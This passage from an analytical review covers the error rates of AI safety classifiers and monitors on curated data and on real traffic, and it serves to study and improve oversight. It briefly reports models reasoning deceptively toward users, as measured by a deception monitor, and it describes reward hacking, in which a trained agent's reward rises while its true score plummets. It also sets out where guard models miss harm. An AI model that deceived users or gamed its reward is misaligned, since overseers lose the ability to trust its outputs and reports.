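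The same system card covers a monitor for which both precision and recall have been reported. It detects signs in a model's reasoning that the model is deceiving the user, rather than harmful text. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall, and OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from its older model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

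The monitor cannot have the same precision on both models if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. Suppose the 4.8% and 2.1% are flag rates, and the 81% and 84% are the monitor's precision and recall on o3's responses. Then about 4.6% of o3's responses were truly deceptive, and the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. With the same error rates on GPT-5 Thinking, a flag rate of 2.1% would mean that 1.4% of responses were truly deceptive, and precision would drop to 55%. The rate of deception would then have fallen by a factor of more than three from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, while the flag rate fell by a factor of about two.

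### Seven classifiers on 3,000 Polish prompts

Wróbel and colleagues compared their Polish classifier, Bielik Guard, with four others on the 3,000 random, unfiltered user prompts described earlier. The others were HerBERT-PL-Guard, which is also Polish and about the same size as the smaller Bielik Guard, and three multilingual guard models (Qwen3Guard and two sizes of Llama Guard 3). They ran each classifier at its default threshold and counted a prompt as flagged if the classifier flagged it in any category.

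The classifiers use different categories. Bielik Guard covers hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, while Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories and HerBERT-PL-Guard has 14 unsafe categories. Judging prompts by one common definition would have penalised classifiers built for a different one, so the annotators judged each flagged prompt under each classifier's own definitions.

The percentages in the paper correspond to the following numbers of prompts.

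| Classifier | Flagged | Correct | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B v1.1 | 89 | 67 | 22 | 75.3% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 | 67.3% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |

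The smaller Bielik Guard v1.1, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard made almost the same number of correct flags. Their precision ranges from 11% to 78% because Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms as Bielik Guard. (They did not necessarily catch the same prompts, since each had its own definition of harm.)

With only 85 flags, the 77.7% precision estimate is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The gap between the two sizes of Bielik Guard v1.1 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Bielik Guard and the other companies' models is far too large to be.

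The study has several limits. Wróbel and colleagues tested their own model, which was trained partly on prompts that Polish users had sent to language models. The test prompts came from the same kind of source, though none of them were in the training data. HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained partly on translated datasets, which may resemble real Polish prompts less closely. The result also covers only Polish, and the multilingual models may do better in other languages.

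The study cannot measure recall because the annotators read only prompts that at least one classifier had flagged. Bielik Guard could have missed many harmful prompts and still had the best precision. The researchers also could not count the harmless prompts, which they would need to calculate a false positive rate. The rate they report for the smaller Bielik Guard v1.1, 0.63%, matches its 19 false alarms divided by all 3,000 prompts. Dividing by all prompts instead of only the harmless ones understates the rate slightly when harm is rare. If the only harmful prompts were the 66 that it caught, the correct rate would be 0.65%.

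The study also covers prompts rather than outputs, and harmful outputs may be much less common. At least 66 of the 3,000 prompts, or 2.2%, were harmful by Bielik Guard's definitions, which include plain vulgarity. In the OpenAI figures, at most 0.31% of replies were disallowed. If Bielik Guard had the same recall and false positive rate on outputs, and 0.3% of those outputs were harmful, its precision would be at most about 32%.

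### The same classifiers on curated sets

Wróbel and colleagues also tested Bielik Guard on Gadzi Język, a curated set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, 97% of which concern crime. The smaller v1.1 model had a precision of 98.5% on this set, compared with 77.7% on the random prompts.

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 had the same training, but for v1.1 the team corrected a threshold that had made v1.0 flag too much as crime. On Gadzi Język, the correction lowered the smaller model's recall from 70% to 56% and its F1 from 0.82 to 0.71. On the random prompts, the corrected model made 8 fewer correct flags and raised 17 fewer false alarms, so its precision rose from 67% to 78%. A team that chose between the versions by their F1 on Gadzi Język would have kept v1.0, which raised nearly twice as many false alarms on real prompts.

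Results on curated data can also be too pessimistic. On the held-out part of Bielik Guard's own dataset, the smaller v1.1 model had a false positive rate of 3.2%, averaged over its five categories. The same rate on the 3,000 random prompts would have produced more than 90 false alarms, but there were only 19. The comparison is rough, because the curated figure counts each category separately and comes from a version trained on less data. Still, using the precision formula to adjust the curated results for the lower base rate would have predicted a precision of about 40%, roughly half of what the annotators found.

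*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) compares several of these classifiers on public Polish datasets. Baszta is their own classifier, built at the company Billennium to detect the same five kinds of harm as Bielik Guard. One of the datasets, PolyGuard, has 1,725 mostly machine-translated prompts, and 43.7% of the 1,725 are harmful. The table shows their results for three classifiers alongside the precision that Wróbel and colleagues measured.

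| Classifier | Precision, random prompts | F1, PolyGuard | False positive rate, PolyGuard | Recall, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 77.7% | 0.475 | 19.7% | 67.5% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 31.6% | 0.816 | 7.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 11.4% | 0.766 | 8.5% | 98.5% |

On the two curated sets, Bielik Guard comes last by every measure. Baszta was also well behind HerBERT-PL-Guard on PolyGuard, with an F1 of 0.562. Górski and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' ranking on one kind of data does not carry over to the other, and that neither set of results can show that one model is simply better. Their explanation is that a broad classifier that flags a lot does well where harm is common, but its precision collapses where harm makes up a few percent of the traffic.

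Their work on Baszta's thresholds is an extreme example of how a harm-rich test set can hide false alarms. They first fitted the thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, which contains no safe text, and Baszta then flagged every safe text in another dataset as crime. Fitting the thresholds on a balanced dataset instead reduced false alarms to 5.5% of safe texts, but F1 on Gadzi Język, averaged over the categories, fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Testing on Gadzi Język could not have revealed the false alarms. A rule that labels every prompt as crime gets an F1 of 0.91 on it when all the categories are pooled, slightly more than Bielik Guard gets with tuned thresholds.

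Even with the thresholds from the balanced dataset, Baszta's false positive rate was 10% on a set of online posts labelled for cyberbullying and 86% on another set of social media posts. The second rate was so high because the posts that moderators had left up were often full of profanity and insults. Bielik Guard's false positive rate on that set was 23%.

The lower base rate cannot explain why Bielik Guard overtook HerBERT-PL-Guard in precision on the random prompts. The F1 scores and false positive rates on PolyGuard imply that HerBERT-PL-Guard had a recall of about 75% on that dataset, against 39% for Bielik Guard. HerBERT-PL-Guard also had a lower false positive rate, so with those error rates its precision would be higher at any base rate.

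Part of the reversal may come from the thresholds, because Górski and colleagues fitted new thresholds for Bielik Guard, while Wróbel and colleagues used the defaults. The definitions of harm also differ. PolyGuard's labels follow the Llama Guard categories, which HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained to apply, whereas the annotators of the random prompts judged each classifier by that classifier's own rules.

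The false positive rates also moved in opposite directions. Bielik Guard wrongly flagged 19.7% of the harmless prompts in PolyGuard and under 1% of the random prompts. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 8.5% to 17%, but that comparison is uncertain because Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label, and Górski and colleagues counted texts with that label as harmless. Counting them as harmful would have raised the model's false positive rate on the social media posts from 8% to 47%.

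## Why error rates differ between curated data and real traffic

Real traffic usually contains different kinds of text from a curated set, and a classifier makes more mistakes on some kinds than on others. This may be why Bielik Guard's false positive rate was so much lower on random user prompts than on a curated set. A lower base rate cannot explain that difference.

### Error rates as averages

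Suppose the harmless texts fall into several kinds. If kind k makes up a share $w_k$ of the harmless texts, and the classifier wrongly flags a share $F_k$ of that kind, the overall false positive rate is a weighted average:

$$F = \sum_k w_k F_k$$

A classifier might wrongly flag 0.5% of ordinary harmless texts, such as recipes and computer code, and 10% of harmless texts on sensitive subjects, such as a summary of a murder trial. The table shows how it would perform on three mixtures if 1% of all texts were harmful and recall were 90%.

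| Ordinary / sensitive share of harmless texts | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 90% / 10% | 1.45% | 39% |
| 60% / 40% | 4.3% | 17% |

The classifier, its threshold and the base rate are the same in every row. In the middle row, the 10% of harmless texts that are sensitive produce 69% of the false alarms. If someone measured the false positive rate on the 60/40 mixture and then used the classifier on the 99/1 mixture, precision would be far higher than the base-rate formula predicts. It would be far lower than predicted if the two mixtures were swapped.

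Recall is the same kind of average over the harmful texts. In the earlier example of blunt and veiled harm, a change in the mix lowered recall from 90% to 80%. With the false positive rate at 1.45%, that drop would lower precision from 39% to 36%. Precision changes less here than in the table because the false positive rate can easily vary sevenfold, while recall rarely does. The bigger problem is the extra harm that the classifier misses. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that guard models catch a much smaller share of harmful requests when the harm is implied than when it is stated openly.

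### Spectrum effects in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of variation a spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978). Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

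*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* describes how a test's sensitivity (recall) depends on the severity of the disease in the patients who have it, and how its specificity depends on what other conditions the remaining patients have, since some of these can also trigger the test. For harm classifiers, blatant harm corresponds to severe disease, and harmless text on a sensitive subject corresponds to a condition that resembles the disease.

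In medicine, a study that recruits sick and healthy people separately is similar to a curated dataset. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text, such studies tend to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than doctors find in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, the test's precision would be 78% based on the first study and 50% based on the second. A doctor who relied on the first study would therefore greatly overestimate the test's precision, even after correcting for the base rate.

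Their simulations also suggest that the base rate and the error rates often change together. Each simulated person has a true level of some trait, such as blood sugar, and counts as diseased above a cutoff. The test measures that level with some error, so most of its mistakes are about people near the cutoff. When levels fall across the whole population, disease becomes rarer, and the people who still have it are closer to the cutoff on average. Sensitivity therefore falls, while specificity rises because more of the healthy people are far below the cutoff. A review they cite found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests.

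Harm in text is often a matter of degree, so one might expect a classifier to have both lower recall and a lower false positive rate on traffic with little harm than on a harm-rich test set.

### A self-harm detector on Reddit posts and chatbot logs

This happened to the detector Zhang and Ren studied, which flags text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. They built it from 40,000 Reddit posts, using a forum about suicide for the harmful class and a forum for teenagers for the harmless class. On held-out posts, the detector had a recall of 96.0%, a false positive rate of 1.77% and a precision of 98.1%.

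They then ran it on 20,000 texts from an internal log of prompts and responses, where its precision was 30.2%. The percentages in the paper correspond to 89 harmful texts, of which the detector caught 32, and 74 false alarms.

False alarms outnumbered correct flags on the logs because only 0.45% of the texts were harmful. Zhang and Ren blame data drift for the false alarms, but the false positive rate was only 0.37%, about a fifth of the rate on Reddit. It may be lower on the logs because most chatbot traffic looks less like posts about suicide than teenagers' posts about their lives do. However, recall fell to 36%, so the detector became much worse at finding harm.

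They offered two hypotheses for the change in performance. The first is that text from a language model differs from text that people write. The second is that people use language models for a much wider range of subjects than the two forums cover.

To test the first, they rewrote the Reddit test posts with a paraphrasing model. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate barely changed (1.77% to 1.87%). They also checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and more than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity. This check is fairly weak, since one harmless post scores 0.86 against its paraphrase even though the paraphrase adds that the writer has considered "just disappearing". Paraphrased Reddit posts are also a poor substitute for a chatbot's answers.

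Other work supports the idea that style affects error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) compares the error rates of four safety judges across text styles. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that small changes in style can substantially increase the share of harmful texts that judges miss.

To test the second hypothesis, Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on the logs, had people identify its false alarms, and retrained it with a selection of these added as a third class called neutral. In another version, they left out the teenagers' posts and used the false alarms as the only harmless class.

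| Detector, tested on the logs | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.2% | 36.0% | 0.37% |
| Retrained with three classes | 82.2% | 93.3% | 0.09% |
| Retrained with two classes | 75.2% | 95.5% | 0.14% |

These large gains do not test the second hypothesis on its own, because texts from the logs differ from Reddit posts in both authorship and subject. The rise in recall, from 32 to 83 of the 89 harmful texts, is also hard to explain, because all the added examples were harmless. The paper does not say whether the retraining examples were separate from the 20,000 test texts. Any overlap would make the new false positive rates look too low.

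The logs also differed somewhat from real traffic, because Zhang and Ren kept only the texts that all five annotators labelled the same way. This removes the borderline cases, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates the same bias by dropping 241 borderline blood samples and keeping 615 clear-cut ones.

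### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Developers often set a threshold by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, say 5%, and finding the score that only 5% of a set of harmless texts exceed. The threshold then gives a 5% false positive rate on similar texts, but the rate may differ on other texts.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way for five detectors on each of four language models, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the false positive rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

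With only 200 prompts to set a threshold, chance alone could push the false positive rate to about 9%, but most of the rates on real users' prompts were higher. For one detector, Tehabsim and colleagues also set the threshold on equally small samples from a different collection of real prompts, and the false positive rate was lower than with a threshold set on Dolly prompts. Part of the problem is specific to two of the detectors, which had used Dolly prompts as reference examples of harmless text. The WildChat labels are automatic, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be correct flags.

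In this study the false positive rate was higher on real prompts than on curated ones, while Bielik Guard and the self-harm detector had lower rates on real text. The weighted average can explain both results. A collection of general-purpose instructions is probably close to the 99/1 mixture, so real traffic contains a larger share of sensitive text. A test set for a guard model, or a forum where teenagers discuss their problems, is closer to the 60/40 mixture, so the share in real traffic is smaller.

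### Harmless text that sounds alarming

The mixture matters more when the classifier's error rates differ more between kinds of text. On ordinary text, the rates can be tiny. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), language models answered questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and Llama Guard 3 flagged an average of 0.07% of the answers across five datasets.

Classifiers vary widely in how often they flag harmless text that looks alarming. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, which is an attempt to slip unauthorised instructions into a model's input. The guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The percentages imply only about 113 prompts in each group, so false alarms rose from two to twelve. Qwen3Guard went from none to four, and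 two other models had no false alarms. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found a much smaller gap for Llama Guard, which rejected 1.4% of ordinary prompts and 2.2% of prompts designed to provoke needless refusals. These rates correspond to 11 and 22 rejections, so chance could explain the difference.

One remedy is to train the classifier on harmless texts that sound alarming. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations. Every probe had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data. The researchers then reworded prompts so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful (for example, a request for "a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination"). On these prompts, a linear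 probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class had a ROC-AUC of 0.81.

Probes with this much training did learn to give low scores to harmless prompts with violent words in them, so their thresholds could be lowered until they flagged as many of these prompts as the model refused. At those thresholds, however, the probes flagged between 59% and 84% of another kind of harmless prompt, ordinary questions written in the elaborate style of a jailbreak, while the model refused 4% of them. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes had moved the false alarms from one kind of text to another. In the formula, one $F_k$ went down and another went up, so the overall rate could rise or fall depending on the mix of traffic.

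Training on curated examples may not even help with other texts of the same kind. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) retrained two prompt-injection detectors with up to 419 curated harmless prompts that use the language of computer security. The benefit did not extend to 872 similar prompts from outside sources, and adding more curated examples made no difference. These detectors target injection rather than harm, but harm classifiers could easily have the same weakness.

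### Different definitions of harm

If the people who label the traffic define harm differently from the people who labelled the curated set, the difference will look like classifier error. Suppose 1,000 texts out of 100,000 are harmful under a narrow definition, and another 500, mostly crude insults, are harmful only under a broader one. A classifier that perfectly applies the broad definition will flag all 1,500. Traffic labellers who use the narrow definition will count 500 false alarms and report a precision of 67%. If the classifier perfectly applies the narrow definition and the labellers use the broad one, they will report perfect precision but a recall of 67%.

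In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the language models GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,534 responses from AI systems for clinical use and agreed on 67% of them. GPT-5.4-nano alone called 1,147 responses unsafe, while Sonnet alone called 15 unsafe. The 1,147 are false alarms by GPT-5.4-nano if Sonnet's verdicts are taken as the truth, but unsafe responses that Sonnet missed if GPT-5.4-nano's are. The same applies to the 15, with the judges' roles swapped. The paper suggests that the two judges applied different thresholds or interpreted the instructions differently.

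Subtracting a fixed amount does not correct for a different definition, because the size of the effect depends on how much contested text a dataset contains. In the clinical study, the rates at which the two judges labelled responses unsafe differed by 54 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by about 5 points for Grok 4.3.

### Finding the cause of a gap in precision

An operator can check whether a classifier's curated error rates hold on real traffic by comparing two figures. The first is the precision that the formula predicts from the curated recall and false positive rate and the traffic's own base rate. The second is the audited precision, which comes from people reading the flagged texts. In odds, the base rate cancels out of the comparison:

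$$\frac{\text{audited odds}}{\text{predicted odds}} = \frac{R_{\text{traffic}}}{R_{\text{curated}}} \times \frac{F_{\text{curated}}}{F_{\text{traffic}}}$$

If the prediction used the right base rate and the threshold is the same in both places, a base-rate shift cannot produce a ratio well away from 1. Apart from chance, only a within-class shift or a change in the definition of harm can. The base rate needs careful estimation because, when harm is rare, an estimate that is twice the true rate doubles the predicted odds.

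Zhang and Ren published enough figures to do this for their original detector. They tested it on the logs and on 6,000 answers that a language model gave to user-submitted questions.

| | Logs | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 89 of 20,000 | 16 of 6,000 |
| Predicted precision | 19.5% | 12.7% |
| Audited precision | 30.2% | 12.7% |
| Recall (96.0% on Reddit) | 36.0% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate (1.77% on Reddit) | 0.37% | 1.15% |

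On the logs, the audited odds are 1.8 times the predicted odds, because the fall in recall multiplied the odds by 0.37 and the fall in the false positive rate multiplied them by 4.8. The rarity of harm alone would therefore have lowered precision from 98% to below 30%, but the changes in the error rates made up some of the loss.

The prediction for the model answers is exactly right, but only because recall and the false positive rate both fell by about a third and cancelled out. An operator who saw this match might conclude that the curated error rates still held, and would miss a drop in recall from 96% to about 63%. (The figures for the answers are also less reliable. Those for the retrained detectors imply only six harmful answers instead of 16.)

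It is therefore worth estimating the false positive rate on traffic separately. When harm is rare, nearly all the texts are harmless, so

$$F_{\text{traffic}} \approx \text{flag rate} \times (1 - \text{audited precision})$$

The detector flagged 0.53% of the logs and 70% of those flags were wrong, so false alarms made up 0.37% of all logs. The same audit of flagged texts provides both this rate and the precision. Sorting the false alarms by subject shows which kinds of harmless text cause most of them.

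The people who audited the traffic can separate a within-class shift from a change of definition by relabeling a sample of the curated set with the rules they used for the traffic. If the prediction based on the new labels matches the audit, the change of definition caused the gap. Any remaining gap points to a within-class shift. Zhang and Ren would need this step to explain their results fully, because a post in their Reddit data counted as self-harm if it appeared in a particular forum, whereas five people judged each text in the logs. Some of the drop in recall may therefore reflect the difference between posting in a forum about suicide and writing something that annotators would call self-harm.

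## How training a model changes the outputs its harm classifier scores

When training rewards a model for low scores from a harm classifier, the model writes fewer outputs that the classifier scores highly. Most of these are harmful, and the rest are false positives. Their decline changes the base rate of harm and the mix of texts within the harmful and harmless classes. Recall, the false positive rate and precision can therefore all change during training, even though the classifier stays the same.

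### Reward models and a changing policy

Researchers first encountered this problem with reward models, which learn from human judgements and then supply the reward for training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment with Atari games in which the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward kept rising while its game score plummeted.

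Reward models for language models usually learn from human comparisons between pairs of responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the change in responses during training as a distribution shift. A reward model generally cannot match human judgement everywhere, so one that best fits the starting model's responses may be inaccurate on responses that the starting model rarely writes but that training can make common. More comparisons from the starting model would not fix this, because they would still cover the wrong mix of responses.

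Training can greatly change the mix of outputs a classifier scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) cites a case where the average response length rose from 278 to 637 (the paper gives the first figure in characters and the second in tokens, probably by mistake). In *MetaRM* (2024), a reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses as training went on, so it became worse at telling them apart. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a policy improved faster at complying and refusing when it should if the researchers kept adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses.

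A judge can also stay accurate throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's probabilities with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each training run. The probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But there is no answer key for harm, and a small average error can hide large errors on a rare kind of output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that such failures are hard to detect without labelled examples of the outputs that the policy is moving towards.

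### How a reward changes the probability of an output

Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives output y to some prompt, q(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

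$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A short proof by Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, amounts to rewriting the objective as β log Z − β KL(q‖q\*). The first part does not depend on q, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is where q equals q\*. The paper traces the result to earlier work in control theory and reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

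For any two outputs to the same prompt, the formula multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. Only the difference in reward matters, so the policy does not change on a prompt where every possible output gets the same reward.

A real training run may stop far short of this optimum. With β at 0.001, the value in Lee and colleagues' main setting, an output with a reward of 0 would become $e^{1000}$ times less likely relative to one with a reward of 1, which no run of 300 steps could achieve. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training for k rounds, with each round's trained policy as the next round's starting model, has the same optimum as dividing β by k. In the paper's experiments, however, the true reward was higher with repeated rounds than with a smaller β, so the optimum does not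 fully predict what training produces.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are harmful before training, and that the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs under two kinds of penalty, using shrinkage factors invented for illustration.

| | Before training | Same penalty for every flag | Penalty follows the score |
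|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 900 | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless, flagged | 180 | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 100 | 111 | 111 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 8,820 | 9,770 | 9,779 |
| Base rate | 10% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Recall | 90% | 47% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Precision | 83% | 83% | 45% |

In the middle column, the reward is 1 for an unflagged output and 0 for a flagged one. With β at about 0.43, $e^{-1/\beta}$ is 0.1, so training cuts the ratio of flagged to unflagged outputs to a tenth of its original value. Precision stays at 83% because correct flags and false alarms shrink by the same factor. Recall falls from 90% to 47%, even though the number of missed harmful outputs rises only from 100 to 111. That number rises because the unflagged outputs take up the probability that the flagged ones lose.

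The flag rate falls from 10.8% to 1.2%, a factor of nine, but true harm falls by a factor of less than five, so judging the training by the classifier's flags would overestimate the improvement. Putting the newly measured base rate into the precision formula with the old error rates would give a precision of 49%, which is far too low.

In the last column, the reward falls as the classifier's score rises. True positives often score higher than false positives, so they become rarer faster. The column assumes that true positives shrink to 5% and false positives to 30%, again relative to unflagged outputs. Precision then falls to 45%. These reductions would occur if β were about 0.32, every true positive scored 0.95, every false positive scored 0.38 and everything else scored 0, with the flagging threshold below 0.38.

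In general, if training multiplies the true positives by a factor $a_{TP}$ and the false positives by $a_{FP}$,

$$\text{new odds that a flag is right} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a_{TP}}{a_{FP}}$$

Here the odds fall from 5 to 1 to 0.83 to 1, which lowers precision from 83% to 45%. Precision falls when true harm is easier to train away than the harmless text that resembles it. It rises when the reverse is true, for example because most false alarms come from one word that the model can easily avoid. A second round of training with the same two factors would lower precision from 45% to 12%.

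The example also assumes that training does not change the ratio of harmful to harmless text among unflagged outputs. This assumption often overstates how much missed harm remains after training, since missed harm may score slightly higher than ordinary text and so become rarer too. In Lee and colleagues' main run, harm that the judge confidently missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts, although such misses became a larger share of the remaining harm in most of their runs. These results agree with the example's prediction for recall but do not test its prediction for precision.

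The table also simplifies by treating all prompts as one pool, whereas the formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the classifier flags 50% of a model's responses to a request for help with a weapon, and 98% of its responses to a request for a summary of a murder trial. If training makes flagged responses ten times less likely relative to unflagged ones, the flag rate falls to 9% for the weapon request but only to 83% for the trial summary, because so few of the summaries were unflagged before training. Precision can therefore fall even when every flag has the same penalty, if false alarms are concentrated on prompts that are hard to answer without triggering one.

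### Detoxifying a language model in 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an early study from DeepMind, compared flags with human judgements after this kind of pressure. The researchers used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on web text. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments, whose score is meant to be the probability that a text is toxic. Toxicity here means "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" likely to make someone leave a discussion.

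They tried three methods of reducing toxicity, alone and in combination:

- Filtering the training data: they removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents.
- Filtering the outputs: a separate classifier scored up to four continuations of each prompt. The system returned the first with a score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.
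- Steering: a small classifier predicted toxicity from the model's internal activations, and the system adjusted those activations during writing to lower the prediction.

The usual automatic test generates 25 continuations for each prompt and counts the prompts for which at least one continuation has a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Version | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 44% | 87% |
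| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Steering | 25% | 76% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

Human raters also generally gave lower average toxicity ratings to the model versions with lower average Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 samples for each version they tested this way, and at least three people rated each sample.

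After strong detoxification, most outputs that still had a Perspective score above 0.75 were false positives. One text with a score of 0.95 advertised lessons on the double bass and bassoon, and another with a score of 0.90 described a Belgian-style ale. The gap between Perspective's scores and the human ratings grew as the researchers used stronger methods or combined more of them.

Few high-scoring texts support this finding. High scores were rare after detoxification, so the researchers oversampled them, aiming for about 45 of each version's 300 samples to score at least 0.75. They found only three such texts for the most heavily detoxified version, which combined all three methods, so the finding depends mainly on the trend across the other versions. The raters also agreed only moderately (0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the instructions were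 unclear about how to rate sarcasm, quotations and neutral reports of crime.

In a larger set of outputs, 4.1% of the standard model's outputs with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The figures for "gay" imply that the number of high-scoring outputs without the word fell by a factor about ten times as large as the number with it did. Not all of the outputs with the word were false positives. One of the researchers roughly checked 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

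Given the worked example, we would expect this pattern if training removes insults more easily than texts that mention gay people. Those texts may be harder to remove partly because the test supplies the prompts, and a model can hardly continue a text about gay people without staying on the subject.

Welbl and colleagues used filtering rather than reinforcement learning, but the two methods are related. Their appendix analyses an idealised filter that always accepts an unflagged text, accepts a flagged one with a small probability ε, and draws again after each rejection. The resulting distribution is exactly the optimum for a reward of 1 for unflagged text and 0 for flagged text, with ε equal to $e^{-1/\beta}$. Filtering the training data has a similar effect if the new model learns the filtered distribution well. The study is therefore relevant evidence about the end result of training against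 a classifier, but reinforcement learning may take a different path and stop well before the optimum. It can also find kinds of output that the starting model hardly ever wrote, which a filter applied to four samples cannot do.

### Losses for minority groups and dialects

False positives affected the models as well as the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data made the models worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. They measured this by loss, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability.

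The standard model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for text about female actors. Of the four ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss in the standard model but the largest increase after filtering. The standard model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

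The classifier's error rates help to explain the difference between dialects. Perspective scored 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. A check on model outputs suggests that this gap does not reflect real differences in toxicity, although some of it could. The researchers used the tweets as prompts for the filtered model and generated 25 continuations of each. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of the others. Human raters found about the same low level of toxicity in both groups, but with only 100 samples per group they could have missed a modest difference.

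Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text in general. With the strictest filter, the model's loss was roughly that of a standard model a third of its size, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Part of this decline may be due to the smaller training set, although Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting.

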